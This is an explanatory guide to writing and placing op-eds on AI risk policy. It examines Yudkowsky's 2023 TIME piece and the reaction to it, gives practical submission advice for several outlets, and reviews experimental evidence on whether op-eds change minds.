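# Writing mainstream op-eds to influence AI risk policy

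## What an op-ed is for, and the example of Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME piece

An op-ed is an opinion piece published by a news outlet but written by someone outside its staff. Academics, former officials, executives and campaigners write most of them, usually to argue for or against something a government or company might do. Researchers and campaigners who worry about existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe) have published op-eds in TIME, the New York Times, the Financial Times and the Guardian. They mostly want to reach elite opinion, meaning the views of people with unusual influence on policy: legislators, their staff, officials, journalists and policy experts.

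Casual readers can easily confuse op-eds with several other kinds of writing. An editorial gives the outlet's own view and is written by its editorial board, usually without a byline. A staff columnist also writes opinion, but on salary and in a regular slot. An open letter depends on its signatures, so its wording has to suit everyone who signs. A self-published essay doesn't have to satisfy an editor, but it has no ready-made audience. Explanatory journalism reports on how a subject works. Most of Vox's Future Perfect section, which often covers AI risk, is explanatory journalism, even where a writer's sympathies are plain. An op-ed gives its author access to the outlet's readers and some of its standing, and the outlet doesn't have to agree with any of it.

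The New York Times created the modern op-ed page in September 1970, when it opened the page opposite its editorials to outside writers (hence "op-ed"). The paper dropped the name in 2021 and now calls these pieces guest essays.

### Four ways an op-ed might affect policy

An op-ed may change readers' minds. For example, a legislator's aide might read the piece, become more worried about AI, and give different advice when a bill arrives some months later. The last step is the most likely to fail, because even a convinced reader has to keep the new belief and care enough about it to act differently at work.

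An op-ed can also put a subject on the agenda of journalists and officials, even if none of them agree with it. A reporter who thinks the author is a crank can still ask a minister about the claim. Getting officials to act is harder, because a hearing or a draft rule takes months of staff time, and by then journalists have usually turned to other stories.

An op-ed can also make a position more respectable by widening the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public without seeming absurd. Once a well-known magazine has printed a drastic proposal, people who privately agreed may feel able to say so, and milder proposals may start to look moderate. This depends on other respected people publicly supporting the proposal. If they distance themselves instead, the position becomes more embarrassing to hold than before.

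Finally, officials may start consulting the author because of the byline, since they often need an expert at short notice and tend to call someone whose name they know. This can fail in two ways. Officials may never call because the piece has made its author look like a political liability, or they may call and learn that the author has nothing they could use in a draft.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's TIME piece of 29 March 2023 is a good example to trace through these steps. It was much blunter than most op-eds, and it reached the White House within a day.

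### The open letter and Yudkowsky's answer to it

An editor generally wants a news hook, a current event that gives a reason to run a piece now. Yudkowsky's hook was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter also listed slower work for policymakers, including setting up new regulators, tracking large pools of computing power, and establishing liability for harm that AI causes.

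The Future of Life Institute's staff drafted the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. When they published *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), they counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. The FAQs gave part of an answer, which was that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computation. The staff also conceded that the governance work would take longer than six months, and hoped that a pause would help build the political will for it.

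Yudkowsky declined to sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. He is a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation in Berkeley that has focused on the dangers of superintelligent AI for two decades. In TIME, he wrote that the pause would be better than nothing and that he respected the people who had signed, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little to solve it.

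Yudkowsky argued that the danger comes from AI smarter than humans, and that a lab might cross a critical threshold without noticing because nobody can calculate in advance where the thresholds lie. Nobody knew how to make such a system care about people, since engineers could not read the "giant inscrutable arrays" of numbers inside it. An AI far more capable than humanity and indifferent to it would use the world's matter for its own purposes, and humanity would lose any contest with it. He therefore expected, as the obvious outcome, that everyone on Earth would die. Learning to build such a system safely could take thirty years or more, at least half the sixty-odd years AI research had taken to get this far, and if the first attempt proved fatal, nobody would be left to try again. He also thought the labs would not stop on their own, because researchers at each one assumed the others would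 carry on.

The middle of the argument is the least developed. Yudkowsky spent only a few lines on why an AI that nobody has taught to care would kill everyone, so a reader new to the subject has to take much of that step on trust.

If one accepts the premises, though, the policy ask (the specific action an author wants a government or company to take) follows fairly closely. The halt to large training runs has to be indefinite if the safety work needs decades, and it has to be worldwide, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, if a disaster in one country kills people in all of them. Governments would track all sales of GPUs, the chips on which companies train large models, and cap the computing power that anyone may use for training. The cap would fall over time because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Yudkowsky was tempted to allow one exception, for systems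 that work only on biology and never learn to talk or plan, but said he would drop it at once if it complicated matters.

Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement builds a large GPU cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to reduce the risk of large training runs.

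### The question at the White House

On 30 March, Fox News correspondent Peter Doocy raised the subject at the White House press briefing. According to the official transcript, he began with the open letter and asked whether the administration would regulate AI. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, had nothing to announce, but pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from October 2022, and to a "comprehensive process" already under way.

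Doocy then cited an expert from MIRI who believed that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked Jean-Pierre whether she would agree that this did not sound good. The transcript marks laughter in the room, and Jean-Pierre laughed too and remarked on his delivery. Doocy granted that it sounded crazy and asked whether it was. She repeated that there was a comprehensive process, a phrase she used five times in all, and said that the White House had seen the letter and understood the concerns. When he asked whether President Biden worried about AI becoming self-aware, she replied that the administration was taking the matter very seriously. After three more bursts of laughter, she thanked Doocy for the drama and moved on. The next reporter asked about an American journalist detained in Russia and apologised for raising "a little more serious topic".

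The Independent put the laughter in its headline, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks...* (Asher, 2023). Fox News traced Doocy's second question to Yudkowsky's op-ed and asked for a fuller answer. Jean-Pierre referred the outlet to the National Security Council, which had not commented more than 24 hours later.

This was remarkably fast agenda-setting, but Jean-Pierre committed the administration to nothing new, and such efforts tend to stop at that point. The op-ed's contribution is also hard to judge, because Doocy opened with the letter and would probably have asked about AI that day anyway. Yudkowsky supplied the starkest sentence, his prediction of extinction, but the only part of his policy proposal to reach the briefing room was the phrase "indefinite pause". Nobody there mentioned GPUs, a treaty or airstrikes.

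There is some thin evidence that officials later consulted him. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) recalled that the people behind a proposed national ban on new datacenters had asked his opinion of it. He told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a datacenter abroad. They later added a provision against exporting GPUs to countries without similar regulation, and he thought it plausible that his comment had played a part. But this was three years after the TIME piece, and he had co-written a book on the subject in between, so the op-ed was at most partly responsible.

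### The dispute over the airstrike

Among people who already followed AI risk, much of the argument about the piece focused on the airstrike and the sentence about nuclear exchange. Many critics thought the policy would risk nuclear war for nothing. One imagined the reverse case, in which Xi Jinping declared AI an imminent threat to humanity and threatened to bomb Silicon Valley's datacenters unless the United States dismantled OpenAI within six months. Washington would almost certainly refuse, since a government that yields to one such ultimatum can expect another, and it might well speed up its AI research and hide its datacenters. China would then have to back down or start a war between nuclear powers, and neither would lower the risk from AI.

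Other critics worried that people who had never heard the case for AI risk would now first encounter it alongside talk of bombing, and might dismiss everyone else working on the problem too. Researchers have since surveyed some readers. Still other critics said the proposal made sense for Yudkowsky, who considers doom almost certain, but not for anyone who puts the risk at 20 percent or less.

Defenders replied that he had only described how states enforce a treaty. Yudkowsky said much the same in a note dated 30 March, included in a later repost of the TIME text. He wrote that every law ultimately rests on force, and that a writer who asks for a law ought to be honest about this so that opponents can argue about whether the law justifies the force. Defenders also thought readers were entitled to know what he was really asking for. The piece itself says that people outside the industry who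 hear about the danger and sensibly say "maybe we should not" deserve to know what stopping would take.

In a second note, on 31 March, he denied having proposed nuclear strikes. The risk of nuclear exchange in the passage is that the other country might respond to a conventional attack with nuclear weapons, and he supports the taboo against using them first. He also argued that governments should announce well in advance what would make them use force, because he blames a lack of clarity about this for both world wars.

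Yudkowsky is right about the wording, since the piece contains no call for a nuclear strike. But hostile readers were not the only source of the misreading. In an earlier podcast, he had imagined a world in which humanity survived because the United States and China enforced their ban with nuclear weapons. When a reader raised this in the comments on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, another quoted a reply in which Yudkowsky took the remark back and apologised for it.

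The comparison with treaty enforcement is weaker because treaties normally bind only the states that sign them, and the airstrike passage is about a state that has not signed. Yudkowsky conceded this in his second note and called such a threat extraordinary, but he cited Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. A commenter on the reposted *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* agreed that Israel had been right to strike but replied that no treaty had sanctioned the attack and that it broke international law. Osirak is therefore a precedent for a state carrying out such a strike, but not for a treaty making it lawful. Attacks on datacenters are no longer hypothetical, since UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) reports that drones hit three Amazon sites in the Gulf in March 2026.

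Yudkowsky returned to the passage in 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he condemned such attacks as both useless and unlawful, and complained that opponents had invented quotations in which he called for bombing or nuking datacenters. TIME had given him only a day to write the piece so that it would still be topical, but he thought he had worded this part quite carefully. His new example was that if North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored datacenter, the United States and China should warn it that they would destroy the site with conventional weapons, and should mean it. This is a much easier case than the one that had alarmed his critics, a strike by one great power on another, because here the great powers agree and the target is a small, isolated state.

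Two days after publication, Yudkowsky said he had never expected governments to adopt the plan. He hoped that if enough people one day decided they did not want to die, a coalition of nuclear powers could still choose to carry it out. By that account, the piece was mainly an attempt to get people to discuss a drastic option. The airstrike sentence made clear how much he was asking for, but it also gave opponents something to discuss other than whether the danger was real.

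### Would a 10 or 20 percent risk be enough?

Whether the proposal needs near-certainty of doom is something that a rough calculation can help with. Let p be the probability that AI causes human extinction if nobody halts it, and r the share of that risk that a worldwide halt would remove. Let q be the extra probability of a full nuclear war that comes with enforcing the halt, and h the harm of such a war as a fraction of the harm of extinction. Leaving aside the benefits of AI that people would forgo (a real cost, which counts against the halt), the policy is worth having when

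p × r > q × h.

Suppose, pessimistically, that a full nuclear war would kill five billion of the world's eight billion people, so that h is 5/8. Counting future generations as well would make h smaller, which favours the halt. The table shows the largest added risk of nuclear war at which the halt is still the better choice.

| Extinction risk without a halt | If the halt removes half of it | If the halt removes a twentieth of it |
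|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 16% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 79% | 7.9% |

Someone can support an enforced international halt without being nearly certain of doom. A person who puts the risk at 10 percent could accept up to eight percentage points of added nuclear risk, provided that the halt works reasonably well. Whether it works matters as much as the probability of doom (p). The critic who imagined the Chinese ultimatum was arguing about how much the halt would reduce that risk (r) and how much nuclear risk it would add (q). If threats lead governments to hide their datacenters and race faster, r is close to zero, and being surer of doom does little to justify the policy.

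The harsher details of Yudkowsky's proposal depend more on his near-certainty that AI would kill everyone. If the risk is 10 or 20 percent, a halt has to be better than both doing nothing and the alternatives. Governments frightened enough to sign such a treaty could also impose sanctions, cut off chip supplies and fund far more safety research. Yudkowsky could dismiss measures short of a full halt because he expected everyone to die under any of them. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent has to compare those measures one by one, and might well settle for a halt with an end date or exceptions.

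The strike itself is even harder to justify at those odds. The table covers the whole policy, including the datacenters that the threat deters countries from building. Once a nuclear-armed state has built one anyway, the decision concerns only that site. If destroying it would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point and carry a 10 percent chance of full nuclear war, the expected harm is about six times the benefit. A government that believed this one datacenter would kill everyone would find that the benefit exceeds the harm. The country that built it can make the same calculation, so it has less reason to believe the threat when it comes from governments that put the risk at 10 percent.

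## Writing and placing an op-ed on AI risk

Yudkowsky had a day to write for TIME. A writer with more time should first work out who has to act and what those people read. The Scholars Strategy Network's *University of Washington Op-Ed Training* starts with the change the writer wants and who can make it, then turns to the outlets those people follow, and covers the message last.

In an invented example, a researcher at a public university tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and she wants outside auditors at AI companies to have real access to the models and records. It is early December, and six AI companies have told the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the 31st. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. She therefore wants to reach the people writing those standards for a Republican administration and the executives who will sign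 the auditors' contracts. She guesses that both groups read the Wall Street Journal.

The best outlet depends on the author's goal. Congressional staff read Roll Call, which covers Capitol Hill, and its *Opinion submissions* page welcomes forceful persuasion but not personal attacks. Many readers of Transformer, an online publication about AI, work in AI policy or in the industry, and its editors like op-eds that tell those readers what to do. The Washington Examiner (2026) has a conservative audience. Authors who want to reach newspapers in many countries can try the syndication service Project Syndicate, which publishes *Submission guidelines*. The New York Times is usually the most valuable placement, and *New York Times Opinion Guest Essays* sets out the paper's rules.

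The table gives current lengths and procedures. The entries for the Wall Street Journal, Washington Post, USA Today and Los Angeles Times come from The OpEd Project's *Submission Information*, a list updated in October 2025. The other entries come from the outlets themselves.

| Outlet | Words | What to send | When silence means no |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 800–1,200 | Full essay, by form | 3 business days |
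| Wall Street Journal | 600–1,200 | Full draft, by email | Not stated |
| Washington Post | 750 or fewer | Full draft, by form | 1 week |
| USA Today | 650–900 | Full draft, by email | 1 week |
| Los Angeles Times | About 750 | Full draft, by email | 5 days |
| Roll Call | 600–800 | Full draft, by email | 3 business days |
| Washington Examiner | About 600 | Full draft, by email | 1 week |
| Transformer | 800 | Pitch, by email | A few days, after one reminder |

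British papers ask for about the same length. LSE's *Writing opinion articles* tells the university's academics to expect a request for 600 to 800 words. A 750-word draft therefore suits most outlets, though the writer would need to cut it for the Examiner and add some material for the New York Times.

### The news hook

An op-ed about breaking news will compete with many others. USC Dornsife's *So, you want to write an op-ed?* recommends looking for something likely to make news in the coming weeks and pitching at least a week ahead. A writer can also keep a nearly finished draft until an event makes it topical. Rebuttals of other people's columns are a poor choice for the New York Times, which sends them to its letters page.

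A hook that interests editors may still come too late to affect policy. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which campaigns for journalists' rights, advises writers seeking official action to publish while the decision is being made, for instance before a hearing or vote. By the 31 December deadline, the companies should already have chosen their auditors, and many officials will be on holiday. The researcher should therefore aim to publish in mid-December, when companies may still be negotiating contracts. If nobody takes the piece, she can try again with the January standards as the hook.

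### One claim and one policy ask

Her first thesis is overloaded:

> AI companies are racing to build systems that could wipe out humanity, their voluntary promises have failed, and Congress should license advanced models, fund safety research, protect whistleblowers and give independent auditors full access.

This contains three claims and four policy asks. In a 750-word piece, the hook, an objection and the ending take up about 300 words, which leaves roughly 65 for each of the seven. A sceptic can also reject the whole piece by rejecting any one of the claims. If a reader had a 70 percent chance of accepting each claim, independently of the others, the chance of accepting all three would be only 34 percent. (In practice, people who accept one are likelier to accept the rest, so the loss is smaller than that.)

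In her second thesis, she makes one claim, that auditors cannot tell whether a company's safety controls work if they see only what the company chooses to show them. She also makes one policy request, that the January standards guarantee them access to unreleased models, raw test results and staff.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier advises making an op-ed "iterative, not foundational", according to workshop notes on the blog of Crystal Lee, an MIT media scholar who writes as crystaljjlee (2022). He means that it should add a point or two to an existing debate. An author who tries to build the whole case from the ground up usually says too much. The researcher can take for granted that AI companies need auditors, because the companies have already agreed to hire them. She only has to show that the audits might be empty, which she can do without persuading anyone that AI poses an existential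 risk.

To test whether a message is simple enough, USC Dornsife recommends putting it in under 50 words that a 13-year-old would understand. Lee's notes suggest explaining the piece to a friend and then using the words that worked.

Narrowing the argument can mean asking for too little. Yudkowsky, who thought even a six-month pause was inadequate, would presumably say the same about audits. There was also less existing debate for him to build on in March 2023, so he had to explain the basics himself, which left little room for the hardest step in the argument. An author who thinks only a drastic measure would help should ask for it, but should probably make the full case in a book or long essay and link to that from the op-ed.

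### Drafting the piece

Masters, in *Brooke Masters Breakout Session Presentation*, slides from her time as the Financial Times' comment and analysis editor, advised writers to signal early where they are going, make a clear argument and finish strongly. USC Dornsife adds that the author should raise at least one good counter-argument and answer it. The researcher's plan for 750 words does both:

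| Paragraph | Words | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | The 31 December deadline, then the claim |
| 2 | 90 | The policy ask: what the January standards should guarantee |
| 3 | 140 | Her own experience: a company once gave her summaries of its safety tests but withheld the logs |
| 4 | 150 | Why partial access fails, compared with an accountant who cannot see the ledgers |
| 5 | 140 | The objection that access would expose trade secrets, and her answer: secure rooms and confidentiality agreements |
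| 6 | 90 | What is at stake, including her own estimate of the risk |
| 7 | 50 | What officials can still change before 31 January |

**Technical terms.** People in the field use "alignment", "evals" and "frontier model" every day, but most readers don't know these terms or take them to mean something else. An author can write "safety tests" instead of "evals", and "the most capable models" instead of "frontier models". An unavoidable term can be explained in a clause, but a 750-word op-ed rarely has room for more than one or two such explanations.

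**Probabilities.** The New York Times requires an annotated copy with a source for each factual assertion, and will not print a fact that its checkers cannot verify. Nobody can verify that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction, but a researcher can give that figure as her personal judgement if she specifies the event and the period and admits how far other experts disagree. For example, she might write: "I put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly one in ten. Some colleagues think that is far too high, and others far too low." A figure like 12.7 percent would suggest a measurement that nobody has made. Writing only that AI "could" kill everyone is too vague, because readers can't tell whether she means 1 percent or 90. She should add that the policy she proposes makes sense even at much lower odds.

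**The charge of science fiction.** Reporters at the White House laughed when Doocy quoted Yudkowsky's conclusion without the steps behind it. An author can make this reaction less likely by starting with something that has already happened, then moving towards the danger one step at a time and admitting which steps are conjecture. The missing logs in paragraph 3 serve as that starting point, since a reader can find them troubling without believing in superintelligence. Denials like "this is not *The Terminator*" are best left out because they mostly remind people of the film. This advice rests on judgement about craft, and experiments are a better guide to which messages persuade.

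**Employers and money.** Roll Call asks authors who their clients are and whether they have ties to businesses or advocacy groups. The New York Times expects authors to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. An author writing about AI risk should use the pitch to disclose any salary or shares from an AI company and any grants from a funder that campaigns on AI, so that the editor doesn't first learn of them from an angry reader. An author who proposes audits and hopes to work as an auditor also has to say so, because she would profit from her own proposal.

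Authors whose employers must approve public writing should get clearance before they pitch. LSE warns that an editor may want the article by the end of the day, which could be too fast for a press office. Authors can clear the argument and facts in advance, so that only the opening needs updating. They can also find out who can approve an editor's changes at short notice. Staff at AI companies also need to check that their examples reveal nothing confidential. These duties still apply to authors writing "in a personal capacity".

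### Drafting with AI

Most of the likely outlets for an op-ed on AI risk forbid AI drafting. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the New York Times bars AI from "developing and drafting guest essays" and that the Financial Times bans it from the writing process. The Washington Post requires guest authors to confirm that no AI or editing software created or manipulated their text. The Wall Street Journal is more permissive. When the investor Stanley Druckenmiller used AI to write a piece there in August 2026, the opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended it, saying the argument was Druckenmiller's own.

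Smaller outlets' policies on AI use vary too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Opinion submission guidelines* rule out anything written with AI assistance, and Undark's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* extends the ban to pitches and line-editing. Times Higher Education (2024) asks authors to declare and explain any use of AI in drafting, and rejects articles that AI has substantially written.

Some guest authors use AI anyway. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran the AI detector Pangram on about 45,000 opinion pieces from the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal for *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). The share Pangram flagged as wholly or partly AI-written rose from 0.1 percent in 2022 to 3.4 percent in 2025. In the summer of 2025, it flagged 4.5 percent of the three papers' opinion pieces and 0.7 percent of their news articles.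 Most of the flagged authors were occasional contributors, and staff columnists had almost no flagged work.

False alarms probably explain little of the rise, since the detector flagged only 5 of the 5,029 pieces published before December 2022. But it labeled most of the flagged pieces "mixed", which could mean that AI wrote the argument or that it only polished a few paragraphs.

A year later, Albergotti ran the same detector on 310 guest pieces that the three papers had published over a month. It labelled 10 as at least 80 percent AI-written and another 40 as partly AI-written, together 16 percent of the pieces. Russell and colleagues included staff columnists in their totals, so comparing the two results doesn't show that AI use has nearly quadrupled.

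Editors have started checking for AI-written text, even at small papers. The editor of the San Mateo Daily Journal now runs submissions through several detectors. Someone warning the public about AI would look especially foolish if caught using it to write the op-ed, so the safest course is to write without AI and keep dated drafts in case a detector wrongly flags the piece.

### A short pitch or a complete draft

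Editors often decide from the pitch whether to read any further. Al-Gharbi, in *Writing Advice*, describes them as scanning for a reason to stop, such as an idea that is stale or too niche, or a piece likely to bring the outlet trouble. The pitch has to say what the author argues, why it matters now and why this person should write it. Harvard's Center for Health Communication's *How to pitch an op-ed* recommends fewer than 200 words. The researcher's invented pitch has 93:

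> Six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December. The audits will be worth little if the companies decide what the auditors see. I argue that the minimum standards due on 31 January should guarantee access to unreleased models, raw test results and staff. I test AI models at a public university, on a grant from a foundation that favours AI regulation. The finished 750-word piece is below and exclusive to you. I will offer it elsewhere if I have not heard from you by Thursday.

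Guides disagree about whether to send the finished piece with the pitch. Harvard's center says to paste it below the pitch, and USC Dornsife says editors rarely commission an op-ed from someone they don't know. LSE tells its academics never to send an unsolicited article, because editors have no time to read one. The right choice depends on the outlet. American newspapers mostly want a complete draft, and the Examiner refuses to consider ideas alone. British national papers tend to prefer the idea first, as do outlets whose editors like to shape a piece from the start. Transformer asks for a pitch, and Current Affairs' *Writer's Guide* warns that a piece already written may need substantial rewriting. Where an outlet hasn't stated a preference, al-Gharbi's advice to send the finished piece is a sensible default. If the hook is urgent, even an author who pitches only the idea should have a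 draft ready.

### The odds, and trying several outlets at once

Editors seldom publish acceptance rates, but some disclose how many submissions they receive. The Los Angeles Times' *Op-Ed, explained* mentions hundreds of unsolicited submissions a week. Buckley's *Eight tips for bagging a prized op-ed slot* says the Financial Times received dozens of pitches a day, and LSE puts the figure at hundreds a day for editors at national publications.

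Albergotti's 310 guest pieces a month come to about three and a half a day at each paper. If each paper receives 200 submissions a day, it accepts fewer than 2 percent of them. This estimate is very rough, because LSE was writing about British papers. A stranger's odds are probably worse, because editors commission some of what they print. An introduction from someone the editor trusts should improve those odds.

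With odds this low, some campaigners pitch several outlets at once. If each outlet has a 2 percent chance of accepting, five simultaneous submissions have nearly a 10 percent chance of at least one acceptance, and only about a 0.4 percent chance that two editors will want the same piece. If the hook lasts a week, an author who waits three business days for each reply may manage only two attempts, with about a 4 percent chance of acceptance.

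But the calculation leaves out exclusivity. The Examiner and Roll Call both require authors to promise it in writing, so an author who has sent the draft elsewhere would be misleading them. An editor who loses a piece this way may also hold it against the author. For newspapers, it is better to submit to one outlet at a time, with a short deadline when the news is moving fast. Submitting to several is fine where the outlets allow it, as the Los Angeles Review of Books' blog does. An author can also write two pieces on the same subject with different arguments and offer them to different editors.

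Deadlines and reminders don't suit every outlet. Harvard's center suggests sending a reminder after 24 hours if the topic is urgent, another a day or two later, and then a polite note withdrawing the piece. But the New York Times says in *Submit a Guest Opinion Essay* that a review may take at least a day, and it asks authors who use the form not to email individual editors as well.

### Edits and rejection

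The Blog of the APA's *Ten rules of thumb for op ed writing* (2016) points out that an editor can drop an accepted piece if the author won't cooperate, but has no right to make the author say things they don't believe. An author who objects to a change should explain why and offer another wording that solves the editor's problem. On AI risk, the changes to watch for are small, such as "could" becoming "will", or the deletion of the sentence attributing a probability estimate to its source. Lee's notes mention withdrawing a piece when the edits had gone too far.

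Editors usually have the final say on headlines, and the Examiner rewrites most of them. The author can still propose one and ask to see the final version before it runs. This is worth doing because a piece about auditors could easily run under a headline about the end of the world.

Most submissions fail, often for reasons that have little to do with their quality. The Freedom of the Press Foundation offered an op-ed about New York police to every New York outlet its staff could think of, and eventually published it on its own site. The foundation suggests cutting a rejected piece down to a letter to the editor, finding a better-known co-author, or waiting for fresh news. If the Wall Street Journal hasn't replied by Thursday, the researcher can cut her draft to 600 words and send it to the Examiner. If that fails too, she can wait until January, write a new opening about the standards, and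 try Roll Call.

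## Evidence on whether op-eds change minds and policy

If the researcher's op-ed runs, it will probably persuade some of its readers. There is good experimental evidence that op-eds can change minds, although not for op-eds about AI. It is much harder to show that op-eds change policy.

### An experiment with five op-eds

The best evidence comes from Coppock, Ekins and Kirby's *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), which randomly assigned people to read one op-ed or none, then asked everyone the same policy questions. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' answers. The op-eds came from national outlets and were shown with their original logos and bylines, and all argued for libertarian positions.

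The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first run used 3,571 workers on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon site where people do small online tasks for pay. The second used 2,181 policy professionals, a broad category that included congressional staff, journalists, law professors, lobbyists and Wall Street traders. The second run tested only four of the five op-eds because the researchers expected too few professionals to fill a sixth group.

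The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Op-ed | Online workers | Policy professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Users should pay for Amtrak and other infrastructure | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Politicians are bullying climate sceptics | 0.28 | Not tested |
| The US should adopt a flat income tax | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Vouchers should replace veterans' public health care | 0.65 | 0.15 |
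| Wall Street does useful work | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.28 |

The averages and sample sizes come from *Errata*, a list of ten corrections to the article, none of which changes its conclusions. If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 moves a reader from the middle of the control group to a position more libertarian than about 70 percent of that group, and an effect of 0.28 moves the reader past about 61 percent.

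The two averages understate the gap between the groups because the workers' figure includes the climate piece, which moved them least. On the four op-eds both groups saw, the workers moved 0.58 on average, about twice as far as the professionals. The professionals' average also depends heavily on the Wall Street piece, and falls to 0.19 without it.

Readers barely changed their views on subjects their op-ed didn't cover, so they were probably responding to its arguments and not just becoming more libertarian in general. Democrats and Republicans both shifted, but Democrats shifted less. Among the online workers, the average shift was 0.58 points on a seven-point scale for Democrats and 0.88 for Republicans.

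Ten days later, Coppock and colleagues asked the policy questions again without showing the op-eds, and found that about half the effect remained. They questioned the online workers a third time after 30 days and found little further decline. Their explanation is that an op-ed briefly makes readers think more about its arguments, but also teaches them something that lasts. They didn't question the professionals after day ten, so nobody knows whether the effect on them lasted a month.

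The effects are probably smaller outside the experiment. The participants read what the researchers gave them, whereas newspaper readers can skip a piece if its headline annoys them. The participants also saw no opposing op-ed. The researchers say their estimates may be an upper bound.

The professionals who took part may also be unusual. Fewer than 7 percent of the 32,498 people invited completed the survey, and many journalists replied that their employers did not let them take surveys. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair among those who answered, but people willing to do an unpaid policy survey may be more open to argument than those who were not.

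The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank whose scholars published 944 op-eds in 2015, had an interest in the result. Two of the three authors worked there, its scholars wrote four of the five op-eds, and it paid for the online workers' time. But Cato agreed that the authors could publish whatever they found, and the authors registered most of their analyses in advance. The funding is a reason for some caution, but probably not for dismissing effects this large.

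It is less clear how far the results apply to AI risk. Most Americans already have some view of taxes or bankers, but many have never considered whether AI could cause human extinction. An op-ed might sway them more because they have no settled opinion to defend, or they might dismiss the idea as too strange. The effects also varied a lot between op-eds, so the average effect of five libertarian pieces is a poor guide to the effect of any particular piece about AI.

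### What it costs to change a mind

Coppock and colleagues also estimated what it costs to change one reader's mind:

cost per mind changed = cost of the op-ed ÷ (number of readers × share of readers who change their minds).

In their most favourable case, a ghostwriter charges $5,000 to write and place the piece, 400,000 people read it, and 20 percent of them change their minds:

$5,000 ÷ (400,000 × 0.20) = about 6 cents.

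In a more cautious case, the op-ed costs $50,000, roughly the price of an advertisement of the same size in the New York Times. It reaches half as many people and persuades half as large a share of them:

$50,000 ÷ (200,000 × 0.10) = $2.50.

The authors consider 50 cents to $3 a reasonable range for the cost of changing one mind. The readership figure is uncertain, because it assumes that a quarter of the people who read an opinion section read any given op-ed. A changed mind may also be only a small shift in opinion, because the authors counted people as agreeing if they scored above the control group's midpoint, and someone could cross that midpoint by moving slightly. If half of these changes fade within ten days, the cost of a lasting one doubles, to about 12 cents in the first case and $5 in the second.

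Rejection further raises the cost of each published piece for unknown authors. If a researcher spent $1,000 worth of time on each submission and editors accepted 2 percent of them, each published piece would cost her an average of $50,000, about the same as in the cautious case. Reusing rejected drafts would lower this considerably.

Even a persuasive op-ed hardly changes national opinion. Coppock and colleagues estimate that about 0.2 percent of American adults read even the most successful op-eds. If a tenth of those readers changed their minds, national opinion would shift by 0.02 percentage points, or one adult in 5,000, which is far too small a change for an opinion poll to detect.

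An author trying to influence elites can reasonably ignore this figure, because what matters is which people change their minds. But in a small group, an op-ed may persuade very few people. In the experiment, op-eds raised agreement among the professionals by 12 percentage points on average. If ten officials are drafting the January standards and all of them read the researcher's piece, she should expect to persuade about one. If half the effect fades within ten days, there is a good chance that none of them will still be persuaded by then.

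### Readers of Yudkowsky's piece

In April 2023, soon after Yudkowsky's piece appeared in TIME, the Existential Risk Observatory tested it on American readers. The Observatory campaigns to make the public more aware of extinction risks. It recruited 350 people through Prolific, a site for finding survey participants, and showed each of seven news items to 50 of them. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading or watching.

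Forty-eight percent of Yudkowsky's readers showed more awareness afterwards, meaning that they added AI to their list of three events that might cause human extinction, or moved it higher. The table shows the average change on the other two measures among readers or viewers of each item.

| Item | Rise in estimated chance of extinction from AI (percentage points) | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
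| TIME, Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| The Economist | About 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News, video | About 8 | 0.7 |
| TIME, Barten and Yampolskiy | About 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article | About 4 | 0.9 |

These readers mostly didn't dismiss the case for AI risk, though some critics had feared that newcomers who met it alongside talk of airstrikes would. Their concern rose as much as that of people who read the second TIME piece. This is weak evidence, because the participants had agreed to read whatever they received, and the study didn't measure what they thought of Yudkowsky or of other people working on the problem. A legislator's aide might also react quite differently.

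Groups of 50 are too small for the table to be read as a ranking. The standard error of a percentage p from n people is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Yudkowsky's 48 percent, this is √(0.48 × 0.52/50), or about 7 points, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 34 to 62 percent.

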